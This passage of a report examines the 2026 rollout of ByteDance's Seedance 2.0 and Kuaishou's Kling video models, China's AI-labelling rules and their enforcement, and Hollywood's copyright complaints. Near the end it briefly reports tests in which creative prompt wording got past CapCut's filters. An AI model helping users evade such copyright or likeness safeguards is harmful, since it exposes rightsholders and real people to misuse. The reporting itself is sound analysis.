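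There is no sign that viewers could open Kling 3.0 inside the main Kuaishou app either. Kling AI's site offers a web studio, a downloadable app and an API. The main app does have the advertising system that makes new clips automatically and a livestream feature that generates guessing and detective games. 第一财经 describes both without connecting them to Kling.

### ByteDance's entry points

ByteDance opened Seedance 2.0 in stages over about two months:

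| Entry | Opened in 2026 | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Jimeng and Jianying | 7–8 February | Selected users |
| Doubao and Jimeng, as apps and on the web | 12 February | General users |
| Jianying | Lunar New Year holiday | General users |
| Volcano Engine, public beta | By 7 April | Companies |
| Volcano Engine, full API | 14 April | Companies and individuals |

The first row comes from Osawa's *ByteDance debuts Seedance 2.0*, and the third from Cheng's *How Seedance put ByteDance back in the AI race*, an English version of an investigation by the Chinese outlet 36Kr. Cheng writes "CapCut", but this must mean Jianying, because ByteDance did not bring the model to CapCut abroad until March. It is less clear when Seedance reached Xiaoyunque, the app for small businesses and creators, but by September the app offered it along with AI agents for producing short dramas and comic-style dramas.

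Users could do different things with the same model depending on where they opened it. In the Doubao and Jimeng phone apps, they could record their face and voice to verify their identity, and the app then made a digital double of them for use in generated videos. The web versions and Doubao's desktop program rejected pictures of real faces. Access also seems to have depended on having a Chinese phone number, since Huanqiu reported that people abroad were looking into how to get one.

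An unaffiliated guide, *Where is the Seedance 2.0 Official Website Entry?*, mentions about 500,000 free tokens for trying the model in Volcano Engine's online test centre. This is weak evidence because companies often change such allowances, and ByteDance's launch post doesn't specify how much people could generate for free.

#### From the clip to the viewer

A hobbyist might generate three clips in Jimeng, join and caption them in Jianying, and publish the result on Douyin. ByteDance owns all three apps, though users don't have to use them together. Jianying matters most for people who already edit there. As Sacra points out about CapCut, they can generate a clip in a program they already know, without opening a new account or exporting a file.

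Studios can also release short dramas through Hongguo, ByteDance's short-drama app. Every drama they release there appears on Douyin at the same time. ByteDance also encouraged studios to make more dramas. One producer told 36Kr that photorealistic AI dramas earned a revenue-sharing multiplier of 60 to 80, compared with 40 for ordinary live-action dramas, although the multiplier for AI dramas applied to a smaller base. Douyin and related products also offered creators prizes, credits and extra exposure.

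ByteDance's Hongguo doesn't let distributors pay for better placement, so they buy advertising on Douyin, Kuaishou and Tencent's WeChat Channels. Kuaishou can therefore earn money from a drama that a studio made with Seedance.

#### What companies had to sign

Volcano Engine first ran a test for companies, which TechNode's *Doubao surpasses 120 trillion daily tokens as usage doubles in three months* (2026) reported on 7 April. A week later it opened the Seedance 2.0 API to companies and individuals, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance opens Seedance 2.0 API globally as OpenAI retreats* (2026). Some customers must have had access much earlier, because CnTechPost lists the stage effects for February's Spring Festival Gala among the API's uses.

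Although access was nominally open to everyone, customers who wanted to generate many clips at once, or to use the faces of real people who had agreed to it, first had to sign a one-year contract worth at least 10 million yuan. At the list price of about 1 yuan per second, that would buy nearly 2,800 hours of footage. Some small companies tried to pool their orders to reach the minimum. Others could use the more than 10,000 virtual characters that Volcano Engine supplied in place of real faces.

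Zhou Zhipeng, a co-founder of the production company Small Design, received six calls from Volcano Engine's salespeople during one hike in March. He could afford the contract but hesitated, because a better model might come out while his money was tied up in Seedance. He decided to sign the day after the hike, because competition among AI dramas had sped up since the holiday and he thought a studio without the best model might not survive.

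### Ten-hour queues

During the Lunar New Year holiday, users waited up to ten hours for a clip of 12 to 15 seconds. At ten hours per clip, generating the eight clips for a two-minute film one after another would take more than three days. Jimeng soon let users skip ahead in the queue by subscribing and buying credits.

Such queues can cancel out the advantage of a better model. By ByteDance's own figures, a user needs on average about 1.5 attempts with Seedance and 3.5 with Kling to get a clip with satisfactory movement. A Seedance user who waits ten hours per attempt would therefore need about 15 hours on average, while a Kling subscriber who waits ten minutes per attempt would need about 35 minutes.

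ByteDance was short of computing power. Daily use of its Doubao models doubled in the three months to March, passing 120 trillion tokens. Tan Dai, who runs Volcano Engine, attributed the growth mainly to AI video and AI agents, so the two were competing for ByteDance's chips. According to Cheng, language models had priority for computing power inside ByteDance, and the Seedance team trained on less advanced chips than overseas competitors used. Training doesn't necessarily use the same machines that serve customers, but Cheng's account suggests that ByteDance had little computing power to spare.

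The model's size probably made matters worse. People close to the team told 黄 and 樊 that Seedance 2.0 has 296 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and uses only some of them for each clip. If so, that is at least part of what ByteDance meant by a "sparse" architecture. This design reduces the computation for each clip, but the servers still have to hold the whole model in memory.

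黄 and 樊 also see the scarcity as a sales method. In their account, ByteDance demonstrated the model, restricted access until demand had built up, and then sold capacity in batches. It did the same with Seedance 2.5. The two explanations are compatible. The ten-hour queues suggest a real shortage, since an hour's wait would be enough to sell subscriptions, and the 10-million-yuan contracts suggest that ByteDance took advantage of it.

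Cheaper Chinese-made chips may help. An entrepreneur told 36Kr that they are more usable for generating video than for running a language model, because video generation needs a lot of computation but less memory bandwidth.

### Kuaishou's smaller opening

Kling 3.0 went online late on the evening of 4 February, without advance notice or a launch event, according to 302.AI's *Kling O3实测*. At first only top-tier subscribers could use it, so there was no free allowance. It is unclear exactly when Kuaishou's other customers got access. Kuaishou limited demand by price, while ByteDance let in many more people and made them wait.

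Users reached the first Kling model in 2024 through Kuaishou's editing app, KuaiYing. By 2026, Kling was a separate product, and Kling AI directed users to its own web studio and app. This gives Kuaishou more freedom to sell to people who have never used its other products, but it has to persuade each of them to open another account.

The phone app and the API serve different customers. 钛媒体's *可灵成不了Seedance* describes the typical phone user as an individual who wants to make a pet dance or animate a graduation photo, and would rather pick a template than write a prompt. Professionals tend to use the website, where they accept longer waits and more settings. Kuaishou attributes Kling's growth mainly to companies that use the API and professional creators who subscribe.

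Kuaishou put Kling 4.0 on general release on 15 October, according to DoNews. DoNews reports that the API opened at the same time, but 每日经济新闻 gives a specific later date, 28 October. As with Seedance 2.0, companies that wanted to build the model into their own software apparently had to wait longer than people who used it directly.

### The size of the audiences

Kuaishou reported that its main app averaged 417 million daily users and 819 million monthly users in the third quarter of 2026, both records. About half of its monthly users therefore open it on an average day. Daily use has barely grown from the second quarter of 2025, when it averaged 409 million, a figure that Asia Society cites.

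ByteDance is private and doesn't have to publish a comparable figure for Douyin. Asia Society puts ByteDance's daily users at well over a billion, but that covers the whole company, including its apps abroad, so comparing it with Kuaishou's 417 million would tell us little about the Chinese market. Nomura's figures for August show time spent rising on Douyin and falling on Kuaishou.

None of these numbers measures how many people use Seedance or Kling. Clips from either model can also reach both audiences, since creators can post Kling clips on Douyin and Seedance clips on Kuaishou. Around the Lunar New Year, for example, Kling's dancing pets became a trend on TikTok, which ByteDance founded.

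### Distribution or a better model

Sacra's *Kling shifts from models to workflow* argues that distribution now matters more than video quality. Once every model offers sound, consistent characters, longer clips and high resolution, the company whose platform covers every step from prompt to publication wins. ByteDance fits that description better than any other company in China.

In July, MiniMax's salespeople asked potential customers whether they would buy access to its competing model, H3, and the answers were discouraging. The customers thought Seedance made better video, and they also cited its place in ByteDance's apps, Volcano Engine's hold on company purchasing, and the outlets at Douyin and Hongguo. A somewhat weaker model could hardly win them over on price alone. MiniMax instead released H3's weights for anyone to download.

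However, ByteDance already had most of these advantages in 2025. It owned Doubao, Jimeng, Jianying and Douyin when it released Seedance 1.0 and 1.5, but both models trailed Kling. One practitioner told 36Kr that his company had used the older versions perhaps a few hundred times in a year and spent most of its budget on Kling. After version 2.0, he said, "we are begging them to sell". Because the model had improved greatly while the apps were largely the same, this is the strongest evidence that quality decided the contest in early 2026.

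The comparison is imperfect because ByteDance also promoted AI dramas more heavily in 2026 and released the new model just before the most valuable holiday of the year. But customers outside ByteDance's apps switched too. Liu Jiaming, who runs the overseas video service CrePal.ai, told 钛媒体 that he had to advertise Seedance on his home page because users asked for it by name. Distribution wasn't enough for Tencent and Alibaba, which also turned to Seedance despite having enormous audiences and their own video models. According to 黄 and 樊, Tencent obtained Seedance through an intermediary for its online-literature subsidiary until Volcano Engine cut off the supply, and Alibaba quietly used it in a video product.

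Quality could matter a lot to studios even though voters comparing silent clips preferred Seedance to Kling 3.0 only 53 percent of the time. Studios want dialogue, several shots and complicated action, where Seedance's lead is larger, and they pay for every failed attempt. For a studio that makes thousands of clips, a moderate difference in reliability can justify changing its main supplier.

The revenue of Kling's mobile app is also evidence against the idea that distribution alone determines success. In the first quarter of 2026, the app earned more worldwide than Jimeng's, even though Jimeng had Seedance 2.0 for about half of that period. Good templates and clips that spread on other companies' platforms apparently made up for Kling's weaker network of apps. Because these revenues are worldwide, however, they are weaker evidence about China, where ByteDance's network is strongest.

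Distribution could also improve the model by bringing in data, which Asia Society considers one of China's main advantages. But insiders told 36Kr that the Seedance team used almost no Douyin videos and bought large quantities of film and television instead, which weakens the idea that owning a short-video library explains the model's success. Douyin may have helped indirectly. 黄 and 樊 point out that its recommendation system already classifies videos and records how people respond to them, which could make it cheaper to choose and label training material. People close to the deals also told them that some of Volcano Engine's customers had to return data to get a partial refund in computing vouchers. If that is right, customers who build their own services on Seedance may give ByteDance more useful data than Douyin's viewers do.

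By September, ByteDance's competitors had narrowed the gap, and its apps Jimeng and Xiaoyunque had started offering other companies' models alongside Seedance, including MiniMax's H3 and Alibaba's Wan 3.0. Users who prefer one of those models can now switch to it without leaving ByteDance's apps. Platforms had already cut incentives for comic-style AI dramas and moved resources back to live action, which left studios with less reason to pay for the newest version of Seedance.

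## Watermark-free downloads and China's labelling rules

Whether a downloaded clip carries a visible mark depends more on the service used and whether the user paid than on the model. The broadest promise of watermark-free Seedance downloads came from a website that shows no link to ByteDance. ByteDance's own service, Jimeng, apparently offered unmarked files only to paying users. Chinese rules allow services to provide such files on certain conditions, but users who post them must still declare that AI made the clip.

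### Who promised downloads without a watermark

*Best AI Video Generator with No Watermark in 2026*, a page on a website that uses the Seedance name, offers daily free credits and "zero watermarks" to anyone who signs up with a Google account. ByteDance almost certainly didn't write it, because the page lists CapCut, which ByteDance owns, as an alternative and calls its own service better for generating video. It also contains a stray remark about being 14 words short of a 2,500-word standard, so someone probably wrote it to attract search traffic. The site may resell access to the real model, as many others do, but its promises don't bind ByteDance.

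The claim about Jimeng is narrower and better supported. CyberLink's *How to Use Seedance 2.0 in the US* lists "No watermark" as a benefit of all three paid Jimeng plans in February 2026, including a seven-day trial for 1 yuan. CyberLink recommends its own competing product in the guide, and says Seedance 2.0 has native 1080p output, contrary to ByteDance's technical report. But Qian (2026), in *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, a study from the Oxford China Policy Lab, also reports that Jimeng marks free users' output and gives paying users unmarked files.

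Neither account quotes ByteDance's terms, so the exact conditions remain uncertain. Both describe a benefit of subscribing to Jimeng, not a feature of Seedance. By contrast, ByteDance's Volcano Engine directs users of its short-drama service to a watermark-free option and explains the legal requirements alongside it. Qian adds that Seedance's overseas service omits watermarks by default, but doesn't name the service. The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports visible marks on everything from the overseas CapCut release.

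Part of the confusion comes from the word "watermark", which can mean a company's logo, a notice that AI made the clip, or a hidden signal in the picture. CyberLink doesn't specify which a Jimeng subscription removes. If it removes only the logo, a paying user's file could still carry an "AI-generated" notice. But Qian calls the paid versions "unlabelled", which suggests that they lack the notice too.

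Kling's policy is harder to establish:

| | Visible mark for free users | Visible mark for paying users | Hidden label in the file, in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jimeng | Yes, according to Qian | No, according to Qian and CyberLink | Required by law |
| Kling | Yes, according to the site using the Seedance name | Unconfirmed | Required by law |

The entry for Kling's free users is based on a competitor's sales page, which doesn't distinguish between Kling's Chinese and international versions. Kuaishou has an obvious reason to offer paying users watermark-free files, since a studio can hardly release an episode with another company's logo on it, but that doesn't show whether its paid plans include them.

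### What the labelling measures require

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2025. The regulator issued them jointly with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the broadcasting authority. They cover text, images, sound, video and virtual scenes, and set separate duties for the companies that generate content, the platforms that distribute it and the people who post it.

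An explicit label is one that people can readily see or hear. For video, the generating service must put a clear notice on the opening frame and another near the player. Notices in the middle or at the end are optional. If users can download the clip, the file must contain the explicit label. This duty applies where the content might confuse or mislead the public, but Qian notes that the authorities have not clearly defined this condition.

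The measures don't specify how large the notice must be, but a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, covers such details. According to 中国网's *AI内容强制标识管理，为技术创新划定红线* (2026), a commentary on later requirements for short-video platforms, the notice must appear within the first three seconds and measure at least 5 percent of the picture's width.

An implicit label is information in the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with the picture and sound. It must record that AI generated the content and include the provider's name or code and a number identifying the item. The regulators also encourage providers to add an invisible watermark but don't require one. In its published answers about the measures, the Cyberspace Administration explains that such watermarks are still technically difficult or may raise companies' costs.

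A platform such as Douyin or Kuaishou must check uploaded files and add its own notice beside the post. The wording depends on the evidence:

| What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers |
|---|---|
| Metadata identifying the clip as AI-generated | The clip is AI-generated |
| No such metadata, but the user declares it | The clip may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The clip is suspected to be AI-generated |

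In all three cases, the platform also adds its own name or code and a content number to the metadata, so investigators can trace where the clip has been. The platform must also give users a way to declare AI content and remind them to do so.

Users who post AI-generated content must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the labels, or supply tools for doing so. The measures contain no penalties, and authorities punish violations under other laws. Where the state has separate labelling rules for an activity such as film and television production, those rules apply, which could matter for AI short dramas.

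### When a provider may leave out the visible label

Article 9 allows, but does not require, a provider to grant a user's request for a file without an explicit label. The user agreement must first make clear that the user is responsible for labelling the content and for how they use it. The provider must also keep records, including who received the file, for at least six months.

The exemption covers only the explicit label, so the metadata must stay in the file. The article helps an editor who wants a clean shot to cut into a longer film. But according to the regulator's answers, the user must declare the AI content and add an explicit label before showing it to the public.

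The measures don't stop a company from charging for a clean file, so even a 1-yuan trial could be legal. It is less clear that buying a subscription counts as requesting one. The regulator describes a user who actively requests an unlabelled file. A plan that automatically gives every subscriber clean downloads fits that description poorly, unless the subscriber has also accepted the duties that come with them. Volcano Engine's short-drama service explains those duties beside the option, which seems closer to what the regulators intended.

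### One clip from download to posting

If the owner of a noodle shop subscribes to Jimeng and generates a ten-second clip of a long queue outside the shop, the clip needs an explicit label because viewers could easily think the queue was real.

Jimeng may supply a clip without the notice on its opening frame if the clip's owner has requested this and accepted the terms. ByteDance keeps a record of the download. The file's metadata still identifies the clip as AI-generated and names the provider.

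To post the clip on Douyin, the owner has to choose a tag. In May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration told video platforms to offer six, and users can't publish without selecting one. CCTV News' *六类标注必选其一* (2026) lists them: fictional performance, AI-generated content, marketing, reposted material, personal opinion and "no label needed". The clip is both AI-generated and marketing, but the 2025 measures require the owner to declare the use of AI, so they can't leave out the AI tag.

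"No label needed" is meant for recordings of real life, and viewers don't see it. An owner who chose it for an AI-generated clip would break the rules, but the form would accept it. Douyin's next safeguard is the file's metadata. If that is intact, Douyin must tell viewers that the clip is AI-generated, whatever the owner selected.

But ordinary editing often removes metadata. If the owner had added a caption in another program and exported the clip again, Douyin might not find any. If the owner declared that the clip was AI-generated, Douyin would then show only a notice that it "may" be AI-generated, even though the owner knows it is. Without a declaration, Douyin would depend on its detection software, and if that failed, viewers would see an apparently popular noodle shop with no notice.

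The same duties apply on Kuaishou, which offers the six tags plus warnings for dangerous stunts and for disturbing scenes. Kuaishou must also act on metadata from its competitor ByteDance. In September 2026, Beijing's regulator reported that 68 companies had adopted both kinds of label and largely made them readable across platforms, according to MLex's *Douyin, Weibo among 68 Chinese tech companies adopting dual AI labels* (2026).

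### Enforcement in 2026

On 28 April, the Cyberspace Administration announced action against three ByteDance products (Jianying, Jimeng and Maoxiang, an app for creating virtual characters) after finding that they did not label AI content effectively. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reports that local authorities summoned the operators, ordered them to fix the problems, issued warnings and penalised the staff responsible. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) refers to Jianying and Jimeng as CapCut and Dreamina, but the action concerned the Chinese services.

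The regulator didn't explain what the apps had done wrong. Possible causes include Jimeng's watermark-free downloads for subscribers, missing metadata and faulty notices. Its statement also didn't mention Seedance, although Jimeng and Jianying both offered it by then.

The statement gave no details of the penalties, Chen and Cash report for Reuters. Since 1 January, a revised Cybersecurity Law has raised the maximum fine for some violations to 10 million yuan, according to 千龙网's *2026年度抖音网络法治热词发布* (2026). That maximum would be 0.005 percent of ByteDance's planned capital spending for a year. Removal from app stores would hurt far more, and the regulator had already used that penalty against other apps in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*.

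Most enforcement has targeted posts and accounts. The main enforcement totals come from TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026), the regulator's notice *中央网信办从严处置一批短视频内容标注不规范的账号和平台* (2026) and Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026).

| Announced | Result | What the campaign covered |
|---|---|---|
| February | 13,421 accounts penalised, more than 543,000 items removed | AI content without proper labels |
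| July | 241,000 videos removed, 21,000 accounts penalised, 1.275 million tags corrected or added | All six short-video tags |
| September | 5.61 million items removed, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps penalised | AI misuse in general |

Only the February figures are mainly about missing AI labels. Every example in the July notice involves staged scenes, such as a supposed single father delivering food with his child, and none mentions AI. The September total comes from a campaign with 14 targets, including poor labelling and unregistered models.

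The July figure is also small compared with the number of uploads. Qian puts uploads at more than 130 million videos a day across the Chinese internet, so platforms removed roughly one in 32,000 over two months. This ratio shows how much platforms have to check, but it isn't a detection rate, because most uploads break no rule. In early June, Qian still found many unlabelled videos that were obviously AI-generated on WeChat Channels and Rednote, a lifestyle app also known as Xiaohongshu.

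Platforms had meanwhile become stricter about the posting form. CCTV News tested 12 of them for a 6 June report, and ten, including Douyin and Kuaishou, required a tag. JD.com and Baidu's publishing service let the reporter post without one. According to 中国网, the short-video platforms refused to distribute AI videos without proper labels from 14 June.

Stricter checks also catch people who did nothing wrong. 京报网's *原创内容被判“AI生成未标识” 用户把平台告了* (2026) reports on a user who sued a platform for treating original work as unlabelled AI content. Some digital artists have begun livestreaming their work to prove they made it themselves, according to Qian. A false accusation can make a creator lose viewers or income, and it gives honest users a reason to look for ways around the system.

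### What each mark survives

A notice in the picture remains when someone copies, reposts or films the clip from another screen, and viewers can see it without special software. But the required notice on the opening frame may last only briefly, so someone who sees an excerpt can miss it. The notice that Douyin or Kuaishou displays beside a post is separate from the video and may not follow the clip elsewhere.

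Metadata survives when someone passes on the original file unchanged. It is easily lost because it is stored separately from the picture, and many programs and platforms don't keep it when they save a new version. Viewers can't see it, but where it survives, it can identify the service that made the clip. Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) cites Xi'an Jiaotong University researchers who found that tracing responsibility in one cross-border fake-news case took 12 hours, compared with an earlier average of 72.

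An invisible watermark is a faint pattern in the picture or sound, so it can survive a change of format that destroys the metadata. Strong compression can still damage it, and only purpose-built software can detect it. It would help Douyin recognise the noodle-shop clip after editing, but viewers would learn nothing from it unless Douyin displayed a notice.

When all three are missing, platforms have to judge from the footage. Qian cites tests in which commercial detectors scored 91 percent on images made entirely by AI but 55 percent on real images that AI had partly changed. Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0 Omni can both change one person or object in a real clip, and such edits will be especially hard to catch if video detectors have the same weakness.

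Labels work best against careless or casual deception, because people who want to deceive have the strongest reason to remove them. Xinhua reported that Wang Hao, a guesthouse owner in Lanzhou, posted an AI-generated video of his "new Maybach" in August 2025, a month before the measures took effect. Wang drives a van, but old friends saw the video and phoned to ask for loans. He thinks nobody would have believed the clip if it had carried a label.

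Deliberate deception continued under the new rules. Global Times' *China’s MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026) reports that a man surnamed Ma caused public panic by posting an AI-generated video of the glass-bottomed bridge at Zhangjiajie breaking apart as people fled. In a case police publicised in August, a man surnamed Xue posted a fake car crash on Douyin. The police accounts don't identify the models used, but they show that the authorities can punish people for spreading false information whether or not the video is labelled.

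Labels do little to counter false claims that real footage is AI-generated. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) describes a man in Yangzhou who made such a claim about a company's video of a drifting car. The company couldn't have disproved it by pointing to the absence of an AI label, because fake videos often have none either. The Xi'an researchers found that users' scepticism towards unfamiliar content had risen by nearly 40 percent since the measures took effect. Xinhua presents this as a success, but more sceptical viewers may also dismiss real footage more readily.

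## Copyright and likeness complaints, and the release outside China

In February 2026, Hollywood's studios demanded that ByteDance stop Seedance 2.0 from producing clips that used their characters without permission. ByteDance postponed the international launch, added filters and released the model abroad within weeks. In August, it signed an agreement with the studios' trade association. No major studio appears to have sued over Seedance, and the dispute over training on their films remains unresolved. Kling 3.0 seems to have drawn no public complaints of this kind, though probably not because its filters were stricter.

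### Eight days of letters

The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, made the first formal protest on 12 February, the day Seedance 2.0 officially launched. It accused ByteDance of using American works without permission "on a massive scale" (MPA, 2026). Its chairman, Charles Rivkin, said this had happened "in a single day", but selected users had had the model since the previous weekend, and the video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt was already online.

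Disney sent a cease-and-desist letter the next day, which has no legal force of its own but warns that a lawsuit may follow. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Disney accused ByteDance of packaging Seedance with a "pirated library" of Disney characters. Paramount, Warner Bros., Netflix and Sony sent letters over the following week, followed by the MPA on behalf of its members.

| Sender | Date in February | Works named include |
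|---|---|---|
| Disney | 13 | *Star Wars*, Marvel films, *Family Guy* |
| Paramount | Weekend of 14–15 | *South Park*, *Star Trek*, *The Godfather* |
| Warner Bros. | 17 | *Harry Potter*, *Game of Thrones*, Batman |
| Netflix | 17 | *Stranger Things*, *Squid Game*, *Bridgerton* |
| MPA | 20 | Works from several member studios |

Netflix made the most direct threat. It warned of "immediate litigation" and demanded that ByteDance identify every infringement and cut off other companies' access to the model, according to TheWrap's *Netflix Slams ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 as a 'High-Speed Piracy Engine'*.

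ByteDance had already responded to the first letters in a statement to AFP on Sunday 15 February, which Space Daily carried. It said that it respected intellectual property and was strengthening its safeguards against unauthorised use "by users", but it didn't say what the new safeguards would be. Most outlets reported the promise the next day.

The studios objected to the suggestion that users were responsible. Warner Bros. argued that Seedance came preloaded with its characters and that ByteDance could easily have added protections before the launch, according to The Decoder's *Warner Bros. says Bytedance deliberately trained Seedance on its characters*. The studio sent its letter to ByteDance's general counsel, John Rogovin, who used to work at Warner Bros. The MPA wrote that it needed "far more than general statements" and gave ByteDance until 27 February to list its measures in writing.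 The association had never before sent a cease-and-desist letter to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

US senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, and Peter Welch, a Democrat from Vermont, wrote to ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, on 16 March. Blackburn's office published long extracts in *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’* (2026). The senators called the promised safeguards "a delay tactic" and demanded that ByteDance shut the model down and remove unlicensed works from its data. They also accused ByteDance of introducing Seedance "into American markets", although it hadn't yet officially released the model there. The letter didn't legally oblige ByteDance to do anything.

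### Output and training

The studios alleged that Seedance produced videos of their characters and that ByteDance had trained it on their works without permission. The evidence for the first allegation is much stronger, because anyone could watch the clips.

An expert quoted in the Australian Computer Society's *China's Seedance AI video model freaks out Hollywood* thought the clips were perhaps too short to infringe copyright in a storyline. But characters such as Spider-Man and Mario are based on artistic works that copyright can protect, so even a few seconds could infringe. Netflix's complaint extended to costumes, citing videos that reproduced a silver gown from *Bridgerton*. It also said an official ByteDance account had promoted such content with *Bridgerton* hashtags.

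If Netflix is right about the hashtags, ByteDance will find it harder to blame users. The studios have made a similar argument in court against MiniMax, another Chinese video company, which advertised its service as "a Hollywood studio in your pocket". Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* suggests that this marketing could count against MiniMax under Supreme Court decisions.

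The evidence about training is less direct. Paramount called it "self-evident" that ByteDance had used its works (TheWrap, *Paramount Insists ByteDance Stop Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI Models*). The MPA called training on the studios' works "a necessary first step" towards infringing output (Davies, *Hollywood studios escalate dispute over ByteDance's 'pervasive copyright infringement'*, Los Angeles Times).

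That isn't true of every clip, because Seedance also accepts reference material. If a user uploads a picture of Spider-Man, the model can copy the costume whether or not it was in the training data. The senators' most striking example is a near-exact copy of an expensive shot from the film *F1*, and a user said the copy cost nine cents to make. If the user uploaded the original shot, that copy is also little evidence of what the model was trained on.

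Clips made from text alone are better evidence. A model can't draw a recognisable Darth Vader from the name unless something in its training connected the name to his appearance, but that could have been trailers, posters or fan art. It is therefore nearly certain that the model was trained on pictures of protected characters, but only likely that it was trained on complete films.

Insiders told 36Kr that ByteDance had bought film and television works, but didn't say whose works they were or whether the purchases included the right to train AI. ByteDance also cropped logos and watermarks out of footage for Seedance 1.0. This doesn't show whether the footage was licensed, because cropping would be useful both for licensed broadcasts and for footage taken from other companies' channels.

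ByteDance's public statement didn't address the accusation about training. Midjourney, an American image-generation company that Disney and Universal sued in June 2025, says in its defence that its model learns patterns and techniques as an artist does, and that the company can't actively police tens of millions of users. ByteDance could argue much the same, but a court that accepted the argument about learning might still find that particular clips infringe copyright.

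### Faces and voices

Copyright protects works such as films and drawings, not a person's face or voice. Paramount can object to a copy of a *Star Trek* character under copyright law, but Tom Cruise's objection to a fake version of himself rests on other laws, which vary by state in the United States. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA therefore complained separately about the use of its members' voices and likenesses.

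ByteDance had already suspended a "face-to-voice" feature over deepfake concerns before the studios sent their cease-and-desist letters, according to Intelligibberish's *Disney and Paramount Hit ByteDance With Cease-and-Desist Over Seedance AI Video Tool*. Intelligibberish is a minor website, but its account fits Caixin's report of immediate alarm about deepfakes and the restrictions that followed.

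The name suggests that users could supply a picture of someone's face and get a voice to go with it. The model could only generate a plausible voice for a stranger, but it might have learned the real voice of a celebrity or popular video creator from training footage. Someone could then fake a famous person's speech with only a photograph, which is much easier to find than a clean recording.

In China, users of ByteDance's phone apps could still appear in their own videos after verifying their identity. Abroad, CapCut blocked uploads that contained any real face. This rule is simple to enforce, but it also stops people from making videos of themselves. It doesn't stop users from typing an actor's name without uploading a picture, so the service needs a separate filter for those prompts.

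Actors in China have complained too. The actress Zhao Liying has reportedly sued Douyin's operating company, the company associated with its short-drama app Hongguo, and an individual surnamed Shi. Users had posted scenes from AI dramas on Hongguo with characters who looked or sounded like Zhao. A Beijing court scheduled a hearing for 10 November 2026, according to *Chinese actress Zhao Liying's lawsuit spotlights AI misuse* (Li, 2026). Similar disputes have involved other actors, including Xiao Zhan and Yang Zi.

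The available accounts of Zhao's case don't name the model used to make the dramas. If it was Seedance, ByteDance supplied both the tool and the platform. ByteDance could still face a claim for distributing the dramas if they were made with Kling or another model.

### A delay of about two weeks

ByteDance had planned to release Seedance 2.0 worldwide in mid-March. Companies would have used it through BytePlus, ByteDance's cloud service abroad, and consumers through a separate app, according to The Decoder's *Hollywood copyright complaints force Bytedance to shelve global launch*. Osawa and Liu's *ByteDance Suspends Launch of Video AI Model After Copyright Disputes With Hollywood* first reported that ByteDance had put the launch on hold. Sources close to the company confirmed the pause to Caixin on 16 March, according to *ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute*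 (2026).

Copyright was the reported reason, but ByteDance's scarce computing power may have been another, since a wider release in mid-March would have put more demand on it.

CapCut began offering the model to some paying users no more than nine days after Caixin's confirmation. CapCut lists the stages of the release:

| Date in 2026 | Where CapCut added Seedance 2.0 |
|---|---|
| By 25 March | Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam |
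| 25 March | More markets in Africa, South America and the Middle East |
| 28 March | More markets in those regions and in Europe |
| 31 March | Japan |
| 7 April | United States |

On 31 March, The Next Web described the seven-country launch and noted that it left out the United States and India. By then, CapCut had already expanded the release to other regions. The American release came a week later, three weeks after the senators demanded that ByteDance shut the model down. CapCut's updates don't mention India by name.

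Releasing Seedance 2.0 in other countries first gave ByteDance time to try its filters on paying customers before it faced American users and courts, though Americans could still see Seedance clips on social media. CapCut released the model in Japan a week before it did so in the United States, even though Japan had opened an inquiry into videos that resembled its anime, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood’s MPA*.

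The safeguards became harder to assess when the API opened in April, because CapCut's rules apply only in CapCut. A reseller may add its own checks or have different rules about faces.

ByteDance was cautious again with the next version. On 31 July, CapCut announced Seedance 2.5 for subscribers over 16 in Europe, Asia, the Middle East and South America, but not in the United States. In the same post, CapCut announced an image model that was available to American subscribers immediately, so ByteDance seems to have considered video the greater risk there.

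### What the filters can catch

CapCut checks for protected material at several points. It can reject a prompt or an uploaded file, and it reviews the finished clip before the user sees it. The company also monitors for violations, takes reports from users and works with rightsholders.

These checks catch different things. If a user in Jakarta asks for Spider-Man swinging between the city's towers, software can look for the name. But if the user describes a young acrobat in a red and blue suit with a web pattern, CapCut has to recognise the character in the finished clip and decide whether it is Spider-Man or merely similar. Rightsholders can help by saying which characters to look for, but they can't settle every borderline case in advance.

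The Next Web's March article mentions tests in which creative wording got past the filters and produced characters that suggested a protected figure or real person without quite copying them. CapCut had an outside team try to defeat its safeguards before the launch, but it hasn't published the results, including how many attempts succeeded.

CapCut added an invisible watermark to help it identify Seedance clips that people had edited or shared elsewhere. The watermark can't prevent infringement, but it lets the company trace clips and take action. It would also settle disputes about whether Seedance made a particular clip, which could help a studio as much as ByteDance. CapCut adds a visible mark too, along with Content Credentials, a standard form of metadata that other platforms can read.

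Stricter filters also block legitimate work, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. They could, for example, stop a filmmaker from using the faces of consenting actors.

### The agreement of August 2026

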